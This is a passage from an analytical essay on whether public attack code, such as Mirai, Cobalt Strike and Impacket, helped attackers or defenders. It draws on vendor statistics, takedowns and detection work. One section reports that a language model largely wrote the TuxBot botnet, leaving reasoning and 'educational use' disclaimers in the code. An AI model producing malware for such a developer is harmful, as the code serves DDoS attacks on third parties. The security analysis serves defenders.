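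The flat total does not prove that the release had no effect on the number of infections. Jha had announced that he was retiring, so without the release Mirai might have shrunk as its authors lost interest. The count also relies on the unusual number in Mirai's probes to identify infections, so it would miss any variant whose author had rewritten the scanning code.

### Counting the descendants

In December 2018, Virus Bulletin's *VB2018 paper* (2018) called Mirai the clearest example yet of published source code producing new malware families. In *How many Mirai variants are there?*, Liu and Wang (2018) had just sorted 21,108 Mirai samples into 116 branches. The newest samples in that count are from October 2018, though some people date it to 2023.

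Branches are distinguished only by name. Mirai uses a command containing the word "MIRAI" when it infects a device, and most people who adapted it substituted their own word, such as SORA or MASUTA. Liu and Wang thought names were a poor basis for counting. One set of 9,087 samples had configurations of the same shape under 19 different names, while samples with the single name IZ1H9 came in 26 versions with different attack methods. Some names came from unrelated malware, including Zeus. When Liu and Wang sorted the samples by attack method instead, they got 206 variants, but as with the LockBit samples, neither the number of branches nor the number of variants is a count of gangs.

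Some people who adapted Mirai published their own versions, including MASUTA, OWARI, SORA and OMNI, so by 2018 a newcomer no longer had to start from Jha's code.

The original Mirai relied on passwords, and its best-known descendants added exploits. *Analyzing The Mirai IoT Botnet and Its Recent Variants* (Famera, Hilger and colleagues, 2025) examines Satori, Mukashi, Moobot and Sonic, which together target more than 15 known flaws discovered between 2014 and 2021. Mukashi targeted Zyxel's network storage devices. Satori infected more than 250,000 devices in 12 hours and peaked at almost 700,000, more than Mirai itself. It also targeted a flaw in a D-Link router. Pulsedive's 2026 guide to botnets, *The Operations of the Swarm*, reproduces part of a Metasploit module for the same flaw, but that does not show that Satori's developers used the module.

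Criminals were still producing new families years later. NSFOCUS's *Mirai Botnet's New Wave* describes three that were spreading in September 2023, named hailBot, kiraiBot and catDDoS. Akamai's *You Had Me at Hi* describes NoaBot, which the company first saw in early 2023 and which is linked to cryptocurrency mining.

Jeon, Kim and Lim (2025) say in *Tracking the IoT Botnet's Bloodline* that most current DDoS botnets copy either Mirai or the older Gafgyt, also known as BASHLITE, or at least keep the structure of one of them. Criminals also share setup guides and lists of vulnerable devices. By comparing programs function by function, Jeon, Kim and Lim traced a bot they found in January 2025 back to Gafgyt through a series of botnets by one developer. That developer published the source code of two early versions in 2018 and 2019 and announced the sale of the rest in 2022.

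Jeon and colleagues concluded that attackers with no connection to this developer were now using his code. This is likely, since he had stopped work more than two years earlier. Their other evidence, a Chinese-language page on the new bot's control server, is weaker. The page was a standard notice that no website had been set up there, and anyone can install server software in Chinese.

### Aisuru, Kimwolf and the March 2026 takedown

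Aisuru, which Censys describes as derived from Mirai, appeared in 2024. It spread through routers, cameras and video recorders, and its operators kept looking for new flaws in them. Cloudflare protects websites from attack traffic, and in *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report*, Yoachimik and Pacheco estimated that Aisuru had infected 1 to 4 million devices.

Kimwolf, a version of Aisuru for Android devices such as cheap TV streaming boxes, followed in October 2025. It kept Aisuru's flooding code, adapted for Android, but spread in a new way, through the residential proxy software on many of these boxes. This software lets paying customers send their internet traffic through somebody else's home connection, and a flaw in it also let them take control of the box itself. Home networks normally block outside connections to such devices, so the original Mirai could not have found them.

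Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* recorded an attack of 31.4 terabits per second, about 50 times the size of the attack on Krebs. Pulsedive attributes it to the Aisuru and Kimwolf botnets. Nokia Deepfield (2026), Nokia's network analysis unit, lists an attack of 33 terabits per second in October 2025.

On 19 March 2026, American, Canadian and German authorities acted against the botnets Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Authorities disrupt world's largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026) reported that the four had infected more than 3 million devices. That is over ten times as many as Mirai had when it attacked Krebs, so attacks 50 times as large as that one probably also needed more traffic from each device, which Nokia attributes to faster home connections. The botnets' operators had sold access to other criminals,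 and Aisuru alone issued more than 200,000 attack commands, according to court documents. A Canadian man accused of running Kimwolf was arrested in May.

In a public database of reported malware servers, Censys found that only 9% of Aisuru's known control servers were still active after the takedown, but within four months the number of known servers was more than double what it had been before. Censys warns against treating this as an exact count. Volunteers submit the entries, and they may have looked harder for Aisuru once it was famous.

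Nokia's *One year later* (2026) reported in June that Kimwolf was no longer active, but that more than 20 smaller botnets had replaced it. They competed for the same devices, much as Mirai's early operators had. The typical attack now used 20,000 to 30,000 devices, down from hundreds of thousands. However, the number of devices used in attacks each day had risen over the previous year from about 1 million to between 8 and 9 million. Part of that rise may have come before the takedown. Nokia helped with the takedown and sells protection against these attacks, so it has an interest in reporting both that the takedown succeeded and that danger remains.

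Data from other companies broadly agree that attacks became smaller and more frequent. In its report on the third quarter of 2026, "More swarms, fewer giants", Cloudflare counted more than 8,200 attacks an hour (Cloudflare, 2026). But not every DDoS attack comes from a botnet like Mirai. Cloudflare attributed much of a 519% surge in very large attacks in the first half of 2026 to reflection. In this older method, the attacker sends requests to ordinary servers under the victim's address, and the servers send their much larger replies to the victim.

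### A botnet written with an AI model

In 2026 Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a botnet program called TuxBot after obtaining its complete source code. The developer had combined features from Aisuru and other botnets with a public DDoS toolkit, relying heavily on a large language model to write and adapt the code. The code comments still contained the model's reasoning, including a remark that it should remember code it had written earlier. About 60 files carried a warning, apparently added by the model, that the program was only for education and authorised research.

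Unit 42 judged about 70% of the program functional. The program could find devices, guess passwords from a list of 1,496 pairs, receive encrypted orders and flood a target. It also had three systems for exploiting flaws in devices, but none worked. One was complete, but the rest of the program never used it. The other two failed because parts written at different times did not match. The developer had also copied 30 attack methods from Mirai, but the finished program never used them.

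Unit 42 thinks a careful human review would have caught these mistakes. Its analysts used a few prompts to a language model to repair several broken features, including a backup channel for sending orders, and they expect the developer has done the same. They didn't report getting the main exploit system to work, which would have taken more than one correction. New samples appeared in April 2026, so somebody was still developing TuxBot, but Unit 42 doesn't estimate how many devices the malware has infected.

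A developer, possibly working alone, used published code and an AI model to build a botnet with versions for 17 kinds of processor and a control panel for renting out attacks. Much of what worked, however, was guessing passwords and flooding targets with traffic, which Mirai could already do in 2016.

### The code or the devices?

Earlier botnets had used the same approach as Mirai. BASHLITE had been guessing default passwords on similar devices since 2014, with a shorter password list and a slower way of finding victims. Carna, which also used default passwords, had reached 420,000 devices before Mirai existed. Mirai had infected between 200,000 and 300,000 devices before anyone outside Jha's group had its source code.

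Censys attributes Mirai's long life to the devices it infects. Manufacturers build them on software supplied with the chips and often never update it. In July 2026 more than 500,000 machines on the internet were still running Boa, a web server program its developers abandoned in 2005. Owners usually cannot replace such software themselves, and many never change the factory password. Nokia attributes Mirai's persistence to the growth of residential proxies, which it links to demand from AI companies collecting training data from websites that try to block them.

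These explanations fit the rise and fall in infections better than the release does. The number of infected devices grew when operators found new ways to infect them, and it shrank when internet providers acted. Between September 2016 and February 2017, infections fell by 98.5% on Telefónica Colombia's network but rose from about 100 to about 3,400 on Telefónica's Argentine network. The code was equally available to attackers in both countries throughout the period, so something about the networks must explain the difference.

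But such comparisons cannot show what the code contributed, because it was available everywhere. They explain how many devices attackers could capture, but not how many people were trying to capture them, which is probably what the release affected most. The Dyn attack suggests that an operator could do great damage without developing the program further.

Researchers could help separate the causes by checking whether the total number of infected devices rose after September 2016 or whether Mirai mostly took devices from BASHLITE. The telescope recordings could show this because they include scans by other malware. Knowing who the operators were would also help, because their number could have grown even if the number of infected devices did not. If court records showed that most of the people caught running Mirai variants had never run a botnet before, that would suggest that the code brought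 in new attackers. Kaye's case suggests the opposite, but he is only one person.

It would also be useful to compare Mirai's descendants with botnets that use its approach but none of its code. If those botnets appear as often and grow as fast, the published code probably saves attackers little work. Censys names one, BotenaGo, but doesn't say how many devices it has infected.

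## How many real intrusions use public tools

Mirai's history covers one published program and its descendants. Measuring how much attackers depend on public tools in general requires a large sample of break-ins and a record of what the intruders ran in each. Several security firms publish figures from such samples, with headline numbers ranging from 2% for one famous tool to more than half for offensive security tools as a group.

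Much of the variation between estimates comes from what each firm counts. Firms that investigate break-ins count investigations, firms whose software monitors customers' computers count its alerts, and malware analysts often count malware families.

### One set of break-ins, three shares

Suppose intruders break into ten companies. They use a different private program in each, and in four of the companies they also use the same public command-and-control framework. Security software is good at detecting the public framework, so it raises 30 alerts about it in each of those four networks, but only two about each private program.

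| What the analyst counts | Public | Total | Public share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-ins in which intruders used a public tool | 4 | 10 | 40% |
| Malware families | 1 | 11 | 9% |
| Alerts | 120 | 140 | 86% |

All three shares are correct. The share of families is low because a program that one gang used once counts as much as a framework that four gangs shared. The share of alerts is high because familiar tools trigger more alerts. Most people who ask how many intrusions use public tools want the share of intrusions (40%), but firms that sell detection software can more easily supply the share of alerts (86%).

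### What Mandiant's Beacon figures measure

Mandiant has yearly figures since 2020 for Beacon, the Cobalt Strike implant. Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) covers Cobalt Strike over nearly the same period, and Sophos has since added another year of data.

| Year | Beacon's share of Mandiant's investigations | Cobalt Strike's rank among attackers' tools at Sophos |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 24% | 1st |
| 2021 | 28% | 1st |
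| 2022 | 15% | 1st |
| 2023 | 10% | 2nd |
| 2024 | 5% | 13th |
| 2025 | 2% | Barely in the top 35 |

Sources disagree about what the percentages are shares of. Mandiant's phrase in 2026, "the proportion of BEACON malware observed", could easily mean a share of all malware. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2022* (2022) more clearly gives the first two figures as shares of intrusions.

The 2025 figures support the same reading. Mandiant's percentages for that year's investigations by industry match whole numbers that add up to 412, and its percentages for the most common malware families also match whole numbers out of 412. Beacon's unrounded share of 1.9% corresponds to eight investigations.

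With so few cases, the ranking of malware families means little. The most common family in 2025 was GOLDVEIN.JAVA, a program that downloads other malware, which appeared in 3.2% of investigations, or about 13. Attackers used it in a single extortion campaign against companies running Oracle's business software. One campaign also affected the ranking in 2021, when the second most common family, at 9%, was SUNBURST, which intruders had hidden in an update to SolarWinds software.

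Beacon's 28% in 2021, by contrast, came from many unrelated attackers. Mandiant had seen ten named groups use Beacon, some state-backed and others criminal, along with nearly 650 unnamed clusters of activity. Together they made up between a fifth and a quarter of all the groups it tracked. Each cluster may not be a separate group, since Mandiant often discovers that two clusters are the same people, and it merged 185 of them into other groups that year. Mandiant expected Beacon's use to increase in the following years, but the figure fell by nearly half the next year.

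Part of the fall reflects a change in the cases Mandiant investigated. Ransomware gangs used Beacon heavily, and ransomware fell from 23% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 to 13% in 2025. The newer cases also include North Koreans who got jobs at foreign companies under false identities and had little need for a tool like Beacon because their employers gave them access. But if Beacon had declined only in proportion to ransomware, its share would have fallen from 28% to about 16%. Better detection and action against illegal copies probably explain much of the remaining fall.

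Fewer attackers are using Beacon, but that alone doesn't show that fewer are using public tools. JSPKIT, a freely available web shell (a script that lets an intruder run commands on a web server), was the third most common malware family in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, ahead of Beacon. The implant from AdaptixC2, a public framework for security testers, appeared in 5% of ransomware cases. That is the same share as the ransomware of Qilin, one of the year's two most active gangs.

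### Tools that don't count as malware

The malware figures also leave out much public software. In its 2026 edition, Mandiant lists the password extractor Mimikatz and Impacket, a free Python library for working with network protocols, as tools rather than malware. The same list includes ordinary office and administration software. In its ransomware cases, Mandiant saw commercial and legitimate tools much more often than malware. The most common tools were RAR, which compresses files and helps thieves prepare data to steal, and nltest, a utility for examining a Windows network.

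Mandiant's chart lists RAR and nltest at 7% each and two other tools at 6.5%. Its label describes these as percentages of intrusions, but that can't be right, because 6.5% of Mandiant's roughly 54 ransomware cases is 3.5 cases. The figures are more likely shares of all the tool sightings in those cases, which would mean that many more than 7% of the intruders used RAR. If there were 200 sightings, for example, 7% would be 14, or about one for every four cases.

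Attackers use Windows' own programs even more often. In its 2024 cases, Sophos recorded 4,357 uses of Microsoft programs by attackers and 1,945 uses of other tools. Intruders used Remote Desktop, the service that BlueKeep affected, in 84% of those cases. An intruder with a stolen password can often use it as an employee would. Counting such programs as public tools can therefore change the estimated share of intrusions that use public tools more than any trend does. The choice also matters for judging the effects of publishing attack tools, because these programs would be on victims' computers even if researchers had never released any.

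### Most families are private

In Mandiant's 2021 data, 86% of the 733 malware families it began tracking that year were non-public. Of the 365 families it found in investigations, which included older ones, 72% were non-public and 28% public. These percentages count families rather than intrusions. Beacon is only one of the 365 families, or about 0.3%, but intruders used it in 28% of the cases.

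The counts differ so much because attackers use only a few malware families widely. Mandiant found 81% of the families in only one or two intrusions, and 3.8%, about 14 families, in ten or more. So attackers write or buy many private programs, but the figures don't show how many intrusions involved only private programs. FIN12, a ransomware group that attacked many organisations in 2021, used Beacon and Metasploit along with the Ryuk ransomware and SystemBC, a program that disguises the route of network traffic. An analyst counting intrusions would class FIN12 as a user of public tools, regardless of the other programs it ran.

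The counts also depend on Mandiant's definitions. Mandiant counted a family as public if anyone could get it freely or buy it, and gave Cobalt Strike's Beacon as an example, although its maker vets buyers. The non-public group included programs that criminals sold to a restricted set of customers. It could also include ransomware that a gang built from leaked code and kept to itself. The non-public count may therefore contain many families derived from published source code.

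### Impacket and the 36%

Impacket was the leading attack tool in the 661 cases covered by Sophos's 2026 report. Attackers use its scripts to run commands on other computers in a network and to copy password data from them. It has existed for at least a decade, but Sophos found it in only 0.69% of its cases in 2021. That share rose to 21.43% in 2023, and by 2024 Impacket was the most common tool.

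Sophos reports that Impacket "accounted for 36.01% of all tools" in the newest cases and that use of Impacket rose by 83.08% in a year. The first figure is almost certainly the share of cases in which Impacket appeared, not its share of all tools, because 238 of 661 cases is 36.01%. The second is almost certainly the rise in the number of those cases from 130 to 238, which is an increase of 83.08%.

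Impacket appeared in 130 of Sophos's 413 cases in 2024, or 31.5%. That share grew to about 36%, so most of the 83% rise in cases with Impacket came from Sophos studying 60% more cases.

Sophos also reported that a single Impacket script appeared in 35% of the 2024 attacks. That would be about 145 cases, more than the 130 for the whole Impacket collection. The 35% may be a share of a smaller group, such as the cases that involved Impacket. If it is a share of all attacks, then Impacket was already in at least 35% of cases in 2024, and its share hardly grew afterwards.

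Sophos found Cobalt Strike in 7.51% of its 2024 cases, compared with 25% of attacks over the five years from 2020, but some of that fall may come from a change in the sample. Until 2023 the cases came only from companies that had called Sophos in after an incident. From 2024 they also included customers whose networks Sophos was already monitoring. Ransomware had made up between 68% and 81% of cases in earlier years, and it fell to 40% in the mixed sample. Analysts watching a network often stop intruders early, so some intruders in the 2024 cases may have been stopped before they could install Cobalt Strike.

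The next year's sample changed again. Sophos had begun to offer investigations by the hour, and it suspects this is why it saw four times as many attempts at business email compromise, in which thieves use a company's email to steal money. Most of these cases involved hijacked Microsoft 365 accounts. An intruder who only wants a mailbox has no use for Impacket or Cobalt Strike, so these cases lower the share of all cases that involve such tools.

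Changes in the sample can't fully explain the shift, because Impacket's share grew while Cobalt Strike's shrank in the same set of cases. Mandiant, which has different clients, also saw Beacon decline, starting earlier. Both firms' figures suggest that attackers moved from one public tool to others.

### Alerts and rankings

Elastic, a security software company, reported in its *2024 Global Threat Report* that offensive security tools made up about 54% of its malware alerts. Cobalt Strike alone accounted for about 27%. In the same year, Mandiant found Beacon, Cobalt Strike's payload, in 5% of its investigations, and Sophos found Cobalt Strike in 7.51% of the cases it handled.

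Elastic counts alerts and Mandiant counts investigations, so their numbers don't contradict each other. An alert means that software recognised something, often before it could do any harm, and one computer can raise many alerts. If an attacker's copy of Beacon is detected and blocked, it adds to Elastic's count but probably never leads to a Mandiant investigation. Better detection of a tool can therefore raise its share of alerts while lowering its share of investigations. Elastic's 54% doesn't mean that public tools featured in about half of all break-ins.

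Beacon also ranked first in post-exploitation activity, meaning what intruders do after getting in, in a review of the first half of 2026 by the threat intelligence company Recorded Future. This could be compatible with Mandiant's 2%, because the most popular framework can have a small share of break-ins if intruders spread their choices over dozens of them. The ranking does suggest that Beacon is still in use despite its decline in the incident response data.

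### Litvak's map of 129 tools

Litvak's 2020 study examined who used public code, not how often they used it. He collected 129 open-source offensive tools, searched malware samples and published reports on hacking groups for traces of them, and mapped the tools to the groups that had used them. Those groups included both state hackers and ordinary criminal gangs. The study did not cover Cobalt Strike, which is not open source.

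The method can find borrowed code that incident reports miss. Some of the tools are libraries, pieces of code that a programmer builds into a larger program. An investigator who finds the malware may record it as the gang's own work, although an important part of it came from a public website.

Attackers most readily adopted memory injection libraries, which load a program straight into a computer's memory so that security software has no file on the disk to inspect. The most popular were ReflectiveDLLInjection and MemoryModule. Remote access tools, which give an intruder continuing control of a machine, were also popular, especially Empire, PowerSploit and Quasar. Mimikatz was by far the most popular tool for moving between computers. UACME, a collection of methods for bypassing the Windows prompt that asks permission for major changes, was the most popular tool of its kind, although Asian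 groups seemed to prefer an older program written for Windows 7.

Attackers mostly ignored software for stealing saved passwords and other credentials. Litvak thought this was because criminals could already get better versions on underground forums. Attackers also mostly ignored tools that took real understanding to use, even obviously powerful ones. He suggested that researchers could discourage criminals by making their tools more complicated.

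Both findings help show what attackers would have had without public tools. Free tools added little where the underground market already supplied good ones. Memory injection is harder to judge, because its popularity could mean that free libraries filled a gap, or only that programmers copy working code rather than rewrite it. Many of the people who borrowed these libraries could write malware themselves, so copying code saved them time but did not necessarily make new attacks possible. The remote access tools are more likely to have made attacks possible for more people, since someone who can't program can run them as they are.

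A link on the map also has the same weight whether a group used a tool once or in every attack, so the map can't be used to calculate what share of intrusions involved public tools. It is best read as a list of tools that attackers found useful in 2020.

### What the counts miss

Investigators can only name tools they recognise, and public tools are easier to recognise than private ones, which may leave traces that nobody identifies. Some attackers don't try to hide. In 6% of Sophos's 2024 cases, a computer named "kali" turned up on the victim's network. That is the default machine name in Kali, a free version of the Linux operating system that comes with a large collection of testing tools. Attackers this careless are more likely to appear in the statistics than those who cover their tracks.

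Other gaps push the figures down. Logs were missing in 47% of Sophos's 2024 cases, and in 17% the attackers had deleted them. Logs were missing in 39% of cases where Sophos had been monitoring the network, compared with 66% where companies called for help afterwards. A public tool that an intruder ran in memory and then cleaned up may leave no sign. An intruder can also alter public code enough to make it look private. Sophos found 334 tools ten times or fewer each in 2024. Together they made up 35% of all tool findings, and an analyst who looks only at the most popular tools would miss them.

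Investigators can't always tell who was using a tool. In Mandiant's 2021 data, a quarter of the networks it investigated had more than one group of intruders, and a public tool found in such a network may belong to any of them. In one case, investigators looking into a criminal group's coin miners found two state-backed groups in the same systems. Some users aren't criminals. Mandiant listed penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks to check a company's defences, among the purposes for which the groups it tracked had used Metasploit.

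Authorised tests probably distort counts of alerts more than counts of investigations. If a tester in the invented example used the public framework on an eleventh network and raised 60 alerts, the public share of alerts would rise from 86% to 90%. The public share of break-ins would stay at 40%, because the company would know about the test and have no reason to call in investigators.

Even a perfect count of intrusions that used public tools wouldn't show whether the intruders needed them. Mandiant describes one group, active since at least May 2025, that got into networks with stolen or guessed passwords for remote access. It used Mimikatz and other public tools to explore and to collect more passwords, installed a version of SystemBC to control the machines, and then deployed Qilin's ransomware. The count would include every one of those attacks. But the group got in without an exploit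 and could rent its ransomware, so the public tools mattered only for the steps in between. They may have been hard to replace, or the group may have had a dozen alternatives.

Published exploits seem to matter less for getting in than the attention they receive suggests. Sophos traced 67% of its latest cases to what it calls identity-related causes, mostly stolen or guessed passwords, and 16% to software flaws. The 67% depends on what evidence survived, since Sophos uses "compromised credentials" as a catch-all when it can't tell how an intruder got a password. Mandiant, which has different clients, found that 32% of the break-ins whose starting point it could identify began with an exploit, and the flaws it saw most often were zero-days.

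The decline of Beacon is the closest thing to an experiment on whether attackers need public tools. Attackers largely stopped using Beacon, which had been the most popular tool, yet ransomware gangs listed more victims on their leak sites in 2025 than in 2024, by Mandiant's count. No single tool seems to have been essential. But many attackers could switch to other public tools, including Impacket and AdaptixC2, so the figures don't show how they would have managed without any.

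## What defenders gained from the releases

Defenders, like anyone else, can run and study public attack tools. It is easy to find defenders who learned from these tools or tested their systems with them, but much harder to find anyone who has measured the benefit or checked whether defenders would have managed without the public code.

### Detection rules

Detection rules often look for strings, which are pieces of text inside a program, such as an error message. This rarely works for the public libraries that malware authors build into their programs. According to *Turning Open Source Against Malware* (2020), a guide from Intezer, where Litvak worked, the malware usually no longer contains the library's strings, so investigators seldom notice the library.

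Litvak searched for machine instructions instead, as he explained in *The OST map*. He compiled each public project with many different settings, because the settings can somewhat change the instructions that the same source code produces. He then searched a database of millions of malware samples for the resulting patterns and turned them into rules in YARA, a format that many security products can read. Few legitimate programs contain this kind of code, so a match is a good reason to investigate the program.

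In The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights*, Litvak said that code is harder to disguise than strings. Intezer had already matched code in June 2020 to search for programs containing MemoryModule, a popular memory injection library. The search found many tools belonging to Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, that security products had almost entirely missed.

Defenders could find these programs only because MemoryModule was public, but using it had also saved Lazarus work. Without the library, the group would have needed another way to load its programs into memory, possibly one that defenders couldn't search for. The discovery is good evidence that public code helps analysts find malware, but it doesn't show how many break-ins the new rules prevented.

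Defenders can also write rules without the source code. In November 2022 Google released 165 YARA rules for detecting parts of Cobalt Strike, which customers receive as a compiled program. Google's researchers had found 34 cracked versions in circulation, containing 275 different program files, according to Security Affairs. Each release usually comes with its own version of Beacon, so the researchers needed rules for each version. They left out the current release because cracked copies are typically one release behind, according to IT World Canada's *YARA rules released to detect threat actors’ use of Cobalt Strike*. The rules were therefore likely to catch criminals without flagging testers who kept their licensed copies up to date.

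Old copies had exposed their users before. Cobalt Strike's control servers used to put an unnecessary space in their replies to web requests, until its makers removed the space in January 2019. The following month, according to Recorded Future, the Dutch firm Fox-IT published a study showing that the space could identify the servers. Most users of cracked versions were probably still running older copies, which would have kept sending the space.

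These measures reduced the harm from the illegal copies, so they don't count as a benefit of those copies being available. If criminals had never obtained Cobalt Strike, defenders would have had much less need to detect it.

### Research on Mirai

Researchers also got some use out of Mirai's source code. Antonakakis and colleagues wrote a search rule from its text, which helped them find 594 more Mirai programs on VirusTotal, over half of the 1,028 they analysed. They could be confident in their infection count because, before Mirai appeared, only three internet addresses had sent their network telescope packets with the same unusual number as Mirai's.

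But much of the study didn't need the release. The researchers could have noticed the unusual number in the traffic, or found its cause by taking apart a captured program. Their list of 15,194 attacks came from Akamai's monitoring, which had begun before the source code came out. The release probably saved the researchers time, but it is hard to name a finding that depended on it.

### FireEye's stolen tools

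On 8 December 2020 the security firm FireEye announced that state-sponsored hackers had stolen its red team's tools. FireEye (2020) did not know whether the thieves would use the tools or publish them, so it released hundreds of detection rules with the announcement. SiliconANGLE (2020) reported that FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, put the number of countermeasures at more than 300. FireEye also listed the software flaws people needed to fix to make the tools less effective.

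The company could act this quickly because it had the code and knew what the thieves had taken. Outside analysts would have had to wait until somebody used the tools and left a copy behind. The case supports Bejtlich's proposal that researchers publish detection advice with each tool, since a tool's author can write that advice before any attacker has used the tool.

The FireEye case is weaker evidence that the rules prevented attacks. FireEye had not seen anyone use the stolen tools, and CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert from the US government's cybersecurity agency, also mentioned no reports of malicious use. But both statements date from the time of the announcement. The thieves may also have had little use for the tools, because they contained no zero-days and many were already available in CommandoVM, a free package that FireEye had released for testers.

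*FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020) includes a comparison between the tools stolen from FireEye and those stolen from the NSA, which North Korea and Russia used in attacks that cost more than $10 billion. The NSA's tools were probably more useful to a thief, because the agency builds its own weapons, while FireEye mostly imitated malware it had seen in attacks. FireEye's rules, like Microsoft's fix for EternalBlue, could protect only the organisations that installed them.

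### Practising with real tools

After a simulated attack, FireEye's red team shows the client's defenders how to counter it. Organisations can also run smaller tests themselves with Atomic Red Team, a free collection started by the security firm Red Canary. Each short test imitates one technique from the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue. If a test doesn't set off an alarm, staff can correct their detection rules and run it again.

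Large testing firms would probably manage without public tools. FireEye had been running such tests for more than 15 years, had altered some public tools to get past basic detection, and had built other tools itself. Small firms and companies that test their own security would lose much more.

A test can show that a particular alarm works, but there seems to be very little evidence on whether organisations that run these tests suffer fewer break-ins. Trend Micro calls red teaming a crucial component of stronger defences, which is a widely held opinion. There appears to be no well-known controlled study, and one would be difficult to carry out because organisations that pay for tests usually differ from those that don't. For example, they tend to have more security staff, so they may discover more break-ins and look worse in the records. Researchers would have to assign tests at random among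 similar organisations and then follow all of them for years.

The longest record of defenders' performance is Mandiant's median dwell time, the median number of days intruders spend in a network before being detected. It fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 in 2024, according to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025* (2025). Some of that fall came from ransomware gangs revealing themselves when they demand money, rather than from better defence. In 2024, the median was five days when victims learned of a break-in from the attacker.

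Organisations that discovered intruders themselves also became faster at it, taking a median of 56 days in 2015 and 9 days in 2025. This probably reflects real improvement, although intruders who work faster also tend to be noticed sooner. But the share of break-ins that organisations discovered themselves fell from 62% in 2017 to 37% in 2022, and was 52% in 2025. Companies also bought new detection software and monitoring services during these years, so the figures can't show how much testing with public tools contributed.

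### Why Beacon declined

Beacon's decline is easier to examine because it concerns one tool and the dates of the main measures against it are known. It appeared in 28% of Mandiant's investigations in 2021 and 2% in 2025. Defenders may have become better at detecting it, legal action may have made illegal copies harder to get, or attackers may have moved to something else.

Half of the fall, 13 of the 26 percentage points, came in 2022. Google released its rules only in November of that year, and Microsoft and Fortra did not announce their legal action until April 2023. A change in the mix of Mandiant's cases doesn't explain much of the fall either, since the share with a financial motive went only from 30% to 26%. Earlier detection work is a more likely cause. Cisco had published rules for Cobalt Strike in 2020, and by 2021 Beacon was so common that every security company had good reason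 to concentrate on it. Some attackers had also switched to other command-and-control frameworks, including Brute Ratel and DeimosC2, before Google's rules appeared, according to Help Net Security's *Google seeks to make Cobalt Strike useless to attackers*.

Legal action fits the later years better. The 80% drop in unauthorised copies that Fortra reported covers the two years after the case began, and Beacon's share of Mandiant's investigations fell by almost two thirds between 2022 and 2024. It fell by almost two thirds again in 2025, after an international police operation against illegal copies in July 2024. Mandiant wrote that the decline "may reflect" the operation's success. But defenders were using Google's rules throughout the same period, so the dates alone can't separate the effect of the rules from that of legal action.

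Counts of control servers can help distinguish between the two explanations. If illegal copies had become scarce, the number of Cobalt Strike servers should have fallen sharply. If security software was blocking Beacon on victims' computers, attackers could have kept their servers running but succeeded less often. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) found only a slight decline in Cobalt Strike detections in 2025, the year in which Beacon's share of Mandiant's investigations fell sharply. Cobalt Strike still accounted for more than half of the attack-tool servers that Recorded Future identified, down from about two thirds in 2024, partly because the company had begun tracking more tools.

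This supports better detection as the explanation, as does the gap in 2024 between Cobalt Strike's large share of Elastic's alerts and Beacon's small share of Mandiant's investigations. But server counts have problems too. Recorded Future keeps improving its methods, which could hide a real fall in the number of servers, and it is often impossible to tell a criminal's server from a licensed tester's. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found 42.3% of Cobalt Strike servers in China, and some of their operators may attack organisations that would never call Mandiant. Recorded Future itself thinks Cobalt Strike remains popular partly because defenders struggle to detect and remove it.

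There is good evidence that attackers moved to other tools. In Bridewell's data, Cobalt Strike's share of attack-tool servers fell from 42% to 38.4% in 2025, while the share of Sliver, a free alternative, rose from about 15% to 23.2%. Havoc, another free framework, had 4.7%. AdaptixC2 had 1.5% for the year, but Bridewell began tracking it during 2025 and found more AdaptixC2 servers than Havoc or Brute Ratel servers in each of the year's last three months. Bob Erdman of Fortra told ITPro that attackers had changed their methods in response to the company's legal action, as it had expected.

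Other attackers may have stopped using such tools. Mandiant noted in its 2025 edition that a growing number of break-ins involved no malware, and CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reported that 82% of its detections were malware-free. CrowdStrike counts detections rather than break-ins, but its figure fits the same trend. These attackers log in with valid passwords and use services the victim has already approved. According to Mandiant, both criminals and spies do this to make getting caught less likely.

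The three explanations are connected, because better detection and legal action both give attackers a reason to switch. Detection probably did more than legal action at first, since much of the fall came before the court case. Beacon's high ranking in early 2026 doesn't show that attackers are returning to it. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) ranked tools by the number of exploited flaws associated with them, and a single campaign, StrikeShark, linked Beacon to 13 flaws.

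### Less harm or different tools?

Harm did not obviously fall as Beacon declined. Ransomware gangs listed more victims in 2025 than in 2024, and the median dwell time Mandiant reported rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes that rise largely to long spying operations and to North Koreans working under false identities, so the longer dwell time is weak evidence about Beacon either way.

Defenders may still have gained something. An attacker who gives up a familiar program has to learn another, and may work more slowly or make more mistakes. Without the rules and the takedowns, the number of ransomware victims might have grown faster. These are reasonable guesses, but the figures on Beacon can't confirm them, because they show only which tools intruders used, not how much damage those intruders would have done with other tools.

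The move away from Beacon may also have made detection harder. In 2021, good detection rules for Beacon alone could have helped in more than a quarter of Mandiant's cases. By 2025, the most common malware family appeared in only about 3% of cases, so defenders needed rules for many more programs to cover the same share. Rules for known malware also do little against intruders who use the victim's own software, and Mandiant warns that security products that rely on such rules are no longer enough.

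Defenders can sometimes stop a public tool by blocking software it needs to run. Impacket, the leading attack tool in Sophos's latest cases, requires the programming language Python, which few office workers use. Sophos therefore advises companies to block Python on every computer that doesn't need it.

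## Why Stuxnet's sabotage code was hardly reused

Other attackers made heavy use of one of the Windows flaws that Stuxnet exploited, but they did not reuse the code that broke centrifuges. That code did its damage only on industrial controllers set up like those at Natanz, where Iran enriched uranium, whereas Impacket runs on any computer that has Python. Stuxnet's source code never leaked, although people sometimes cite it as an example of leaked attack code that nobody reused.

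### What became public

By the end of 2010, anyone determined to get a copy of Stuxnet probably could. Falliere and colleagues at Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers by 29 September, around 60% of them in Iran. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems whose team analysed the sabotage code in 2010, attributed the spread to contractors who carried infected laptops and USB sticks from Natanz to their other clients (*To Kill a Centrifuge*, 2013). He also noted that an early version had been on VirusTotal since 2007, although the antivirus industry took six years to recognise it.

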